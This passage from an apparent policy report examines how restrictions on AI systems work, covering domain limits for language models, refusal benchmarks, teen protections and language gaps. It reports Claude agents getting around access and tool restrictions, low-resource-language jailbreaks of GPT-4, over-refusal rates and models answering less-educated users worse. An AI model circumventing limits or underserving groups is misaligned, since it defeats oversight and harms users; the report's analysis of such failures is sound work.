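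| Deadline | May 2028, can be extended | None | Usually none | None |
| Duty to collect data | Yes | No fixed programme | Usually none | None |
| Outside control | NICE can withdraw its support | Police set the threshold | FDA controls the label, not doctors' use | None |
| Cost to the operator | Some staff time | Most of its leads | Lost sales, often small | Almost none |
| Result so far | Still in force | Reversed after a month | Often permanent | At least eight years |

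A restriction that places no burden on the operator can last indefinitely, as Google's did. A burdensome one gives the operator a reason to end it, either by repairing the system or by dropping the restriction. The police dropped theirs because that took one decision, while the repair needed a new algorithm and years of work. Skin Analytics can't drop the second read, because NICE sets the conditions of its recommendation, so the easiest way for it to end the restriction is to produce the evidence. Outside control therefore matters most when a restriction is a heavy burden on the operator.

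These four cases are prominent ones, not a representative sample, and DERM's deadline has not yet arrived. That case may still end with an extension, or with a second read that becomes routine. The Home Office's experience with its new algorithm also shows that a deadline achieves little if missing it has no consequence.

None of the four operators or regulators has published a measurable standard that would end the restriction. NICE comes closest, since it names the evidence it wants, but it doesn't say how much would be enough. It could announce that the second read will stop once DERM's miss rate on dark skin is below 5% with 95% confidence. Skin Analytics would then know it needs at least 59 cancers on dark skin. It could work out in 2025 that English clinics might not supply them by 2028, and would have time to look for the rest elsewhere.

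## Whether a general-purpose model can be held to the domain where it was tested

DERM can only assess photographs of skin lesions, so NICE could limit its use by saying which patients' photographs need a second read, without also having to stop it from giving advice about medicines. A large language model can answer questions on many subjects. If a hospital buys one to answer questions about bills, the same model can also tell a patient whether to stop taking a blood thinner, though the hospital may have tested it on a thousand billing questions and no medical ones. Nothing built into the model confines it to billing, so someone has to make it decline other questions, and it may still answer some of them.

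### Where developers put the limit

The easiest way to limit a model is to give it instructions in a *system prompt*, a text it receives before each conversation. The developer uses this text to specify what the assistant is for and what it must decline. Writing it takes minutes, but the model keeps every ability it had before.

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects requests that the assistant should decline, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model on these pairs along with ordinary requests and good answers.

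A filter leaves the model unchanged and uses a second program to read each request first and block those that look irrelevant. The developer can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell whether a request is in scope from the model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads the request. Developers can combine all of these methods.

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of these methods at IBM, using small models from the Mistral, Granite and Llama families. They tried a system prompt, a probe and three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to irrelevant requests. Preference training showed it a good and a bad reply to each request. Circuit breakers, which other researchers had designed to block dangerous requests, changed the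 activations for irrelevant requests so much that the model could no longer answer normally.

In one test, a Mistral model was allowed to classify and write text but had to refuse everything else. The only refusals in its training were for mathematics and for working out the results of programs.

| Method | Allowed requests wrongly refused | Refusals, kinds of request in the training | Refusals, other irrelevant requests |
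|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse mathematics, but the model still answered 72% of the other irrelevant requests. The remedy was similar to that for other fixes that don't generalise. Fine-tuning gave the best results when the training included many kinds of irrelevant request. Variety mattered more than quantity, since most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. The probe generalised best in this test but also rejected almost a fifth of the requests it should have allowed. Circuit breakers did well when variety was low, but small changes in their settings could ruin the result.

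The last column is the closest to real use, because a developer can't list everything that people will ask a billing assistant.

### How well models keep to their instructions

Most businesses that build on a language model rely mainly on the system prompt. To find out how well that works, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, and what to say when it declined, with examples. The researchers then asked each assistant 50 questions that it should answer and 3,351 that it should refuse. The second set came from an existing collection of multiple-choice exam questions. These are some of the results in English:

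| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Irrelevant questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% |

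The first five are closed models, which only their makers can modify, and the rest are open-weight models that anyone can download. The three flagship closed models almost always kept to their role. Some of the smaller and cheaper ones answered nearly every request, and others refused a large share of the requests they were supposed to answer. When users disguised irrelevant requests, most models refused far fewer of them, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still refused more than 95%.

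Both kinds of mistake matter, and their relative importance depends on how many messages are off topic. Suppose a billing assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are off topic. At the rates in the table, GPT-OSS would answer about 39 of those 200 and turn away 67 people with billing questions. Mistral would answer almost none of the 200, so a hospital that looked only at refusals of off-topic requests would choose it, but it would turn away about 2,600 people with billing questions.

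All of these models are more than a year old, and the leading ones of late 2026 probably do better. The test was also easy in one respect, because an exam question about physics looks nothing like a question for a bank. But a patient who asks a billing assistant "Did I really need this scan?" might be disputing a charge or asking for a medical opinion.

Lei and colleagues improved some models' performance by adding a reminder after each user message to focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on ordinary irrelevant questions rose from 70% to 98%, and it still accepted 98% of relevant ones. But the same reminder lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of relevant questions from 97% to 57%. A developer therefore has to test a reminder on each model, and again when the supplier replaces the model.

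### Reading the limit from inside the model

A check on a model's activations does not depend on the model following an instruction. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes such a check, built for two sizes of Gemma-2, a small open-weight model from Google. The check needs only examples of in-scope requests, so the developer doesn't have to guess what out-of-scope requests will look like.

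A language model processes text in a series of layers. The check uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that translates the activations in each layer into features, many of which match recognisable ideas such as company earnings or software updates. For each request, it keeps the ten strongest features in each layer. From the in-scope examples it then estimates *P*(*j* | *i*), the probability that feature *j* is active in one layer when feature *i* was active in the layer before. A new request gets the score

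average of −log *P*(*j* | *i*)

over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. A pair with a probability of one half adds 0.7 to the sum and a pair with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9, so unfamiliar sequences of features produce a high score. The system rejects requests that score above a threshold.

The check worked well when the irrelevant text was very different from the allowed text. With posts from online discussion groups as the allowed domain, the larger model caught 95% of the sentence pairs in one unrelated dataset while wrongly rejecting about 5% of the posts. Catching 95% of film reviews meant wrongly rejecting 34% of the posts. The hardest test used CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant covering 150 specific purposes. When set to catch 95% of the requests outside those purposes, the check wrongly rejected 48% of the legitimate ones with the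 larger model and 83% with the smaller one. An established alternative, which compares the original model with a version trained on the allowed domain, did better on very different text but also rejected more than half of the legitimate requests on CLINC150.

Some of the errors occurred because the subjects overlap. When Shaheen and Mendelson allowed business news and treated technology news as out of scope, the technology stories that got through were mostly about profits and acquisitions. A better detector would not remove this overlap, because an article on Intel's earnings belongs to both subjects.

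Shifting a model's activations can also make it refuse directly. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes a way to do this in models that handle images and text, so that they decline questions outside a chosen scope. The method produced more refusals of out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. Telling the model to play a restricted role did worst, with almost no refusals in some settings.

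#### Who gets turned away by mistake

Shaheen and Mendelson warn that a check like theirs could wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. They did not measure this, but it could happen because the check treats unfamiliar requests as irrelevant, and the way someone writes can make a request unfamiliar. Suppose that 9,000 legitimate billing questions come from group A and 1,000 from group B, whose members use a dialect that was rare in the examples. If the check rejects 3% of A's questions and 23% of B's, it rejects 270 from A and 230 from B, or 5% of the total. The hospital would see an acceptable error rate and might not notice that almost a quarter of B's billing questions are turned away.

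OffTopicEval shows a gap of this kind between languages, even without such a check. With ordinary instructions, Mistral refused 27% of relevant questions in English and 51% in Hindi. With the reminder added, it refused 20% in English and 81% in Hindi. A developer who tested the reminder only in English would have recorded an improvement.

Shaheen and Mendelson recommend setting the threshold on traffic that represents the real users and watching for patterns in the errors. The second step requires the hospital to know each user's group, and a billing assistant usually has no reason to ask.

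### Questions inside the domain that the model can't answer

A model that stays on its subject can still make errors within it. Many business assistants search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that closely match a document but that the document doesn't answer. For example, a hospital's billing guide may explain payment plans without saying whether they cover dental care. A filter that checks the topic will let through a question about dental payment plans, and the model may then make up a plausible answer.

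Peng and colleagues produced about 10,000 such questions from news articles. They had a language model list an article's claims, hide some of them and guess the missing ones. Guesses that the article didn't support became the basis for new questions. The model's labels of which questions the article could answer matched human judgement about 95% of the time. A hospital could use the same method on its own billing guide to measure how often its assistant invents a policy.

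Limiting a model to the domain where it was tested would matter less if models reliably declined questions they couldn't answer, but in 2025 they did not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Models almost always declined to answer one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but some almost never declined on a set of medical questions with missing information.

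Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made them worse, reducing abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models' working sometimes expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't.

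#### How often models guess

A more recent test asks factual questions and counts guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly:

wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

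In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% of its answers right. A different model, Grok 4.20, had the lowest hallucination rate at 17%, which means it guessed on about one in six of the questions it did not get right.

This rate matters in practice. Suppose two models each answer 57 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 60% gives about 26 wrong answers, so 69% of its answers are right. The one with a rate of 17% gives about 7 wrong answers, so 89% of its answers are right. A user who can't check the answers would be much safer with the second model.

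A model with a low rate is not necessarily useful. Another version of the Artificial Analysis page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach 1% by declining almost everything, just as a selective classifier can reach high accuracy at very low coverage.

The firm also publishes an overall index, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero whenever *p* is more than 50%. A developer who trains a model to do well on the index will therefore teach it to answer even when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That may be acceptable in a quiz, but few people would accept those odds for advice on a drug dose.

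Even a model that never guessed would not keep to its validated domain. It may answer a medical question confidently and correctly although nobody has tested it on patients like the one asking. The model's confidence does not show which subjects the developer has tested, so the developer has to give the model that information.

### Agents that get around restrictions

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which take actions such as filling in forms or running software. An agent that meets a restriction can stop or look for another way to finish the task.

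Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that its users had not intended. Two of the four kinds of behaviour it lists involved getting around a restriction, either on access to data or on one of Claude's own tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. They show that an agent may try to get around a limit, but because Anthropic found them by looking for failures, they can't show how often an agent respects one.

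*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by removing live web access from its internal evaluations. This limit is much firmer than an instruction because it does not rely on the model's behaviour. A hospital can do the same on a smaller scale. If its billing agent has no password for the prescription system, the agent can't easily change a prescription, however it interprets its instructions.

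Limits on access only restrict what the agent can do, though, not what it can say. It can tell a patient to change the dose without a password, so the hospital still depends on instructions, training and filters to control its advice.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act bases most of its duties on a system's intended purpose, which the provider states. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the Act has separate rules for companies that make such models. These companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models released before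 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of these rules requires the maker to show that the model works for a particular group in a particular use. That duty falls on whoever gives the model a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide which emergency patients to see first, so a hospital that gave its billing assistant that job would have to test it, describe its accuracy and known risks, and arrange human oversight. These duties start in December 2027 for uses on the list.

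The rule works less well when users change the purpose. Suppose the hospital describes its assistant only as a billing tool, but the assistant answers patients' questions about chest pain. The hospital has arguably not changed the intended purpose. The Act requires instructions to cover foreseeable misuse only for high-risk systems, and a billing assistant isn't one. A provider may therefore be able to avoid the high-risk rules by stating a narrow purpose, without having to measure how well the model keeps to it. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking for results like those in OffTopicEval, with separate figures for different groups of users.

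Adding a limit through training creates few new duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the maker of a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Refusal training on a few thousand examples uses a tiny fraction of that.

Ordinary liability law covers some of the cases that the Act misses. Lei and colleagues mention Air Canada, whose chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its attempt to blame the chatbot. But the question was about fares, so even perfectly restricting the chatbot to airline business would not have prevented the error.

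### Does broader competence make limits unnecessary?

The opposing view is that these limits address a shrinking problem. A specialised classifier fails abruptly outside its training data, whereas a language model that is good at many subjects tends to be reasonably good at neighbouring ones. As models improve, they do badly in fewer areas, and refusals deprive more people of correct answers. Someone who can't get a doctor's appointment may get no medical advice if the billing assistant refuses to give it.

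Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, is wrong on 30% of those in its weak areas, and makes no errors elsewhere. A filter blocks every request in the weak areas and mistakenly blocks 5% of the others.

| | Weak areas are 20% of requests | Weak areas are 2% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented | 600 | 60 |
| Right answers lost in weak areas | 1,400 | 140 |
| Right answers lost elsewhere | 400 | 490 |
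| Right answers lost per error prevented | 3 | 10.5 |

When the weak areas shrink, the filter prevents fewer errors but makes slightly more mistakes elsewhere. In the second case, the filter is worth having only if a wrong answer does more than 10.5 times as much harm as losing a right one.

However, limits also block fewer right answers when models are better. Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly refused only about 0.2% of relevant questions in OffTopicEval. At that rate, the second filter would lose about 20 right answers outside the weak areas instead of 490, and 2.7 right answers per error prevented instead of 10.5. This estimate is probably too optimistic for real traffic, where the boundary is less clear, but it means that a more competent model is not automatically a reason to remove the limits.

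The argument also assumes that someone has checked where the weak areas are. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, or about 143 per subject. If a model gets 10% of a subject's questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from roughly 5% to 15%. A developer who divided those 143 questions among ten groups of users would have 14 for each, and 14 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 19%. A model with broader uses has more combinations of subject and group to test, so its developer may be unable to show that it works for a small group even if it is competent almost everywhere.

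Broader competence is therefore a good reason to let a billing assistant help with a recipe, where a mistake does little harm, but a weaker reason to let it advise on drug doses, where one wrong answer can easily do more harm than withholding ten right ones.

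## Excluding children and speakers of some languages from general AI assistants

Limiting the subjects an assistant covers doesn't help users it serves badly on most subjects. A 14-year-old can become dependent on a chatbot whatever they talk about, and a model that is weak in Yoruba is weak in it whether the question is about medicine or cooking. The provider can keep such users out, give them a different version, or serve them and accept the failures. Children are hard to keep out because the provider can't see users' ages and many children want to use the assistant. A user's language is much easier to detect, since the first message usually reveals it, but providers seldom turn anyone away because of it.

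### Character.AI stops open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, many of them invented by its users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after a romantic relationship with one of these characters, and his family sued the company in October 2024. The company first tried to fix the chatbots, introducing changes on the day of the lawsuit that were meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with them, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November 2025, with a limit of two hours a day until then, Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories.

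In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said it was responding partly to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This kind of failure differs from a misread scan. If the harm comes from hours of intimate conversation rather than particular sentences, a better filter won't remove it, and the company would have to change the product itself. The company also had less principled reasons. Families were suing, regulators were asking questions, and the restriction affected only about 10% of its 20 million users.

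Character.AI said it would check ages with both its own and outside tools. In a January lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the ban applied only to users who said they were under 18. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general later claimed that 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. The ban removed a feature but left accounts open, so those accounts don't prove that it failed.

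Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without its large legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). It had also lost its teenage users, but a rival can't conclude from this case that restricting minors ruins a chatbot company.

The platform will probably survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million and will keep the service running if the court approves the sale at hearings on 7 and 8 December. No under-18 accounts will pass to the new owner, so the sale goes further than the original ban. The announcement makes a general commitment to high safety standards but no specific promise about teenagers in the future. Disney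 is separately buying a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Character.AI adopted the restriction voluntarily, and neither deal clearly obliges anyone to keep it.

### OpenAI's version for teenagers

OpenAI gives teenagers a modified version of ChatGPT instead of excluding them. Since August 2026, it has automatically placed people in ChatGPT for Teens if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that guides students through homework, reminds them to take breaks, and is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI applies extra settings, instructions and filters to the teenager's account rather than using a separate model.

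OpenAI does not exclude teenagers because, without a safe version, "they're going to go to a less safe model experience", said Lauren Jonas, who runs its work on youth and families, in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Separating users by age also helps OpenAI with its adult customers. When the company announced its age-prediction system in January 2026, it said the system would help it "treat adults like adults". One planned use was an adult mode that could produce erotic content. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the mode and that the company postponed it indefinitely.

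#### Guessing who is a child

Users can type a false date of birth, so OpenAI also runs a model that predicts age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may base its prediction on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the stated age. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the result and age information such as a date of birth.

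The age-detection model classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated by The Decoder. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode by mistake who regard the identity check as an invasion of privacy.

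Because adults greatly outnumber minors, even a low error rate among adults affects a lot of people. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so about 900 million of them are adults. Suppose the model catches 88% of minors and wrongly flags some share of adults:

| Adults wrongly flagged | Minors in teen version | Adults in teen version | Adults as share of teen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88 million | 18 million | 17% |
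| 10% | 88 million | 90 million | 51% |

How many such errors a provider should accept depends on what happens to the people it flags. Let *p* be the chance that a user is a minor, *H* the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and *C* the harm of treating an adult as a minor. Flagging the user does less expected harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

If *H* is 19 times *C*, the provider should flag anyone with more than a 5% chance of being a minor. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT for Teens loses some features and can recover them with a selfie, but an adult who is locked out loses much more. If that makes *C* five times as large, the cutoff rises to about 21%, and the provider misses more minors. A mild restriction can therefore cover more minors than a severe one.

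#### How well the teen version works

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, rates the product an "unacceptable risk". The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, and gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. Its researchers ran a set of prompts before the August launch and repeated it afterwards on accounts that OpenAI had moved to the new version.

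Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Some results were worse than before the launch, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of anything else OpenAI changed in those weeks.

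The age check also failed. Test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI disputes the findings and says the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Some of the age check's signals, such as usage patterns, may need longer than a test lasts, but a real 13-year-old with a new account would also be unprotected during that time.

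Fowler (2026), who worked on the tests, concludes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that ChatGPT should be for adults only until OpenAI fixes it. The results on crisis referrals support this temporary exclusion, but the results on age prediction count against it, because an adults-only rule would depend on the same check that left those test accounts in the adult version. The rule would also give teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age, whereas patients turned away from a skin-cancer app have no reason to pretend to have lighter skin.

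### Where excluded teenagers go

Jonas's argument is a prediction about displacement, and a simple calculation shows what it requires. Let *m* be the share of excluded teenagers who move to a substitute and *r* the harm that the substitute does to each of them, as a multiple of the harm from the original product. Exclusion reduces total harm when

*m* × *r* < 1

Teenagers excluded from a chatbot may switch to another company's, or to the adult version of the same one by giving a false date of birth. If the substitute is twice as harmful, exclusion still reduces total harm as long as fewer than half of them switch. If it is equally harmful, exclusion reduces total harm unless all of them do.

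There is very little direct evidence on *m*. Character.AI's ban removed chat from up to two million people at a known date, which should have made it a good case to study, but there don't seem to be any published figures on where they went. In *It's Time for Accountability*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points to the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual roleplay. That popularity shows that substitutes exist, but not that their users came from a stricter product.

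The nearest measurement comes from age checks on pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied American states that required these checks. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from another doesn't give *m*, and most of the people searching were probably adults who didn't want to show identification. Still, the study is good evidence that many users of a restricted service look for an unrestricted one.

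Teenagers can get homework help from any assistant, but a companion chatbot may be harder to replace, because a teenager who loses a character after months of conversation can't find that same character elsewhere. Some may look for a substitute, and others may stop using companion chatbots.

The calculation also leaves out how the product helps teenagers. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a Washington technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans, arguing that they cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This objection is stronger against an adults-only ChatGPT than against Character.AI's ban. Without ChatGPT, students would lose help with schoolwork as well as a chatbot to confide in, whereas Character.AI removed the feature that caused the concern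 and kept others.

The reply to the displacement argument is that one company's restriction can change what others do. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he hoped the ban "raises the bar for everybody else". If rivals follow, *m* falls because excluded users have fewer alternatives. OpenAI added restrictions for teenagers over the following year but chose not to copy the ban. It also faced lawsuits of its own, so its behaviour is weak evidence of a norm. Americans for Responsible Innovation would rather have Congress impose a duty of care on every chatbot company, partly because companies can quietly drop voluntary limits. A law that covers the likely substitutes would address displacement more directly than one company's example, though it couldn't easily reach a model that teenagers download and run themselves.

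On balance, the displacement argument favors a restricted version over a ban if the product has real uses for teenagers and the restrictions work. It does not justify a version that misses a quarter of crises. For a product whose main use is harmful, a ban would do more harm than good only if *m* were very high or the substitutes were much worse.

### Languages the model speaks badly

The gap between languages has narrowed but not closed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes results on a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages:

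| Language | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88% | 91% |
| Hindi | 86% | 90% |
| Swahili | 82% | 88% |
| Yoruba | 66% | 81% |

The models made almost as few errors in Hindi as in Spanish. In Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, the fast version made nearly three times as many errors as in Spanish, and the reasoning version about twice as many. Yoruba speakers therefore lose more than Spanish speakers when the provider gives them the fast version instead of the slower reasoning one. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and translated exams measure knowledge better than whether a reply reads like natural Yoruba.

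Safety training can also fail to carry over from English to other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of these languages for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. That model is long out of date, but the result explains why a model's weakness in one language doesn't only affect people who speak it, since anyone with a translation program can use that language to get around the safeguards.

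#### Restrict, warn or serve

Few providers now exclude a language. Google came closest with Bard, its first chatbot, which opened in English in March 2023 and reached about 40 languages that July. In the documentation for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, Meta instead lists eight supported languages and strongly discourages developers from using the model for conversation in others without further training and controls. The model will still answer in many of them. Anthropic has published Claude's scores in other languages as a percentage of its English score, which warns developers, but a person typing in Yoruba may never see the warning.

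Serving people anyway is often the right choice. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, turning Yoruba speakers away from the fast version of GPT-5 would make sense only if *k* exceeded 66/34, or about 1.9. For the reasoning version, *k* would have to exceed 81/19, or about 4.3. Most questions won't reach these thresholds, but one about a drug dose could, and the provider might then restrict that subject in Yoruba and leave the rest available. The calculation assumes that people who are turned away get no answer at all, but many would ask in English instead, which may introduce mistakes of its own.

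#### What targeted training has achieved

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, trained an open model to follow instructions in 101 languages, more than half of which had little data. Volunteers wrote some of the training examples in languages they spoke. The model outperformed earlier open models with similar language coverage. Extra safety training cut its harmful answers to adversarial requests by 78–89%, as judged by human experts.

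Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) had less success in *The Language Barrier*, where training a model to behave safely worked well in widely used languages but produced little improvement in others. They traced the problem to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns language from huge amounts of text. The Aya team probably did better because it started from a model pretrained on 101 languages, whereas Shen and colleagues used one pretrained mostly on English. A few thousand examples can teach a model to decline a request in Zulu only if it already understands Zulu fairly well. Otherwise, the developer needs much more text, which for many languages may not exist.

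### Exclusion that nobody chose

An assistant can also turn people away because of what it infers about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B a short biography of the user before questions on science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The models tended to answer less accurately when the user seemed less educated or less fluent, and did worst when both were true.

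Claude 3 Opus also declined about 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in many of its replies to less educated users. It sometimes withheld answers from them that it gave correctly to others, so it can't have lacked the knowledge.

In this report's terms, coverage fell from about 96% to 89% for one group. No one had set a threshold for that group or notified its members, and Anthropic had not decided to serve them less. The cause could be safety training that teaches a model to be careful with people who might misuse or misunderstand an answer, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

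These are old models, and few real users introduce themselves with a biography. Later work has found related effects from more natural signals. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, such as by adding typing errors or uncertain wording. Four models became 7–9% more likely to advise the patient to manage the problem at home. The study measured medical advice rather than refusals, so it isn't a replication, but the result is arguably more worrying because people who are less fluent or more anxious do write that way. Lei and colleagues' finding that Mistral refused legitimate questions more often in Hindi than in English fits the same pattern.

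Testing for this kind of exclusion takes little effort. A provider needs about 200 questions per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 11% from one of 3.6% at the usual 5% significance level. It can write the questions and user descriptions itself, whereas Skin Analytics has to wait for rare patients. It is harder to know which descriptions to try, and whether an invented user with poor English writes like a real one.
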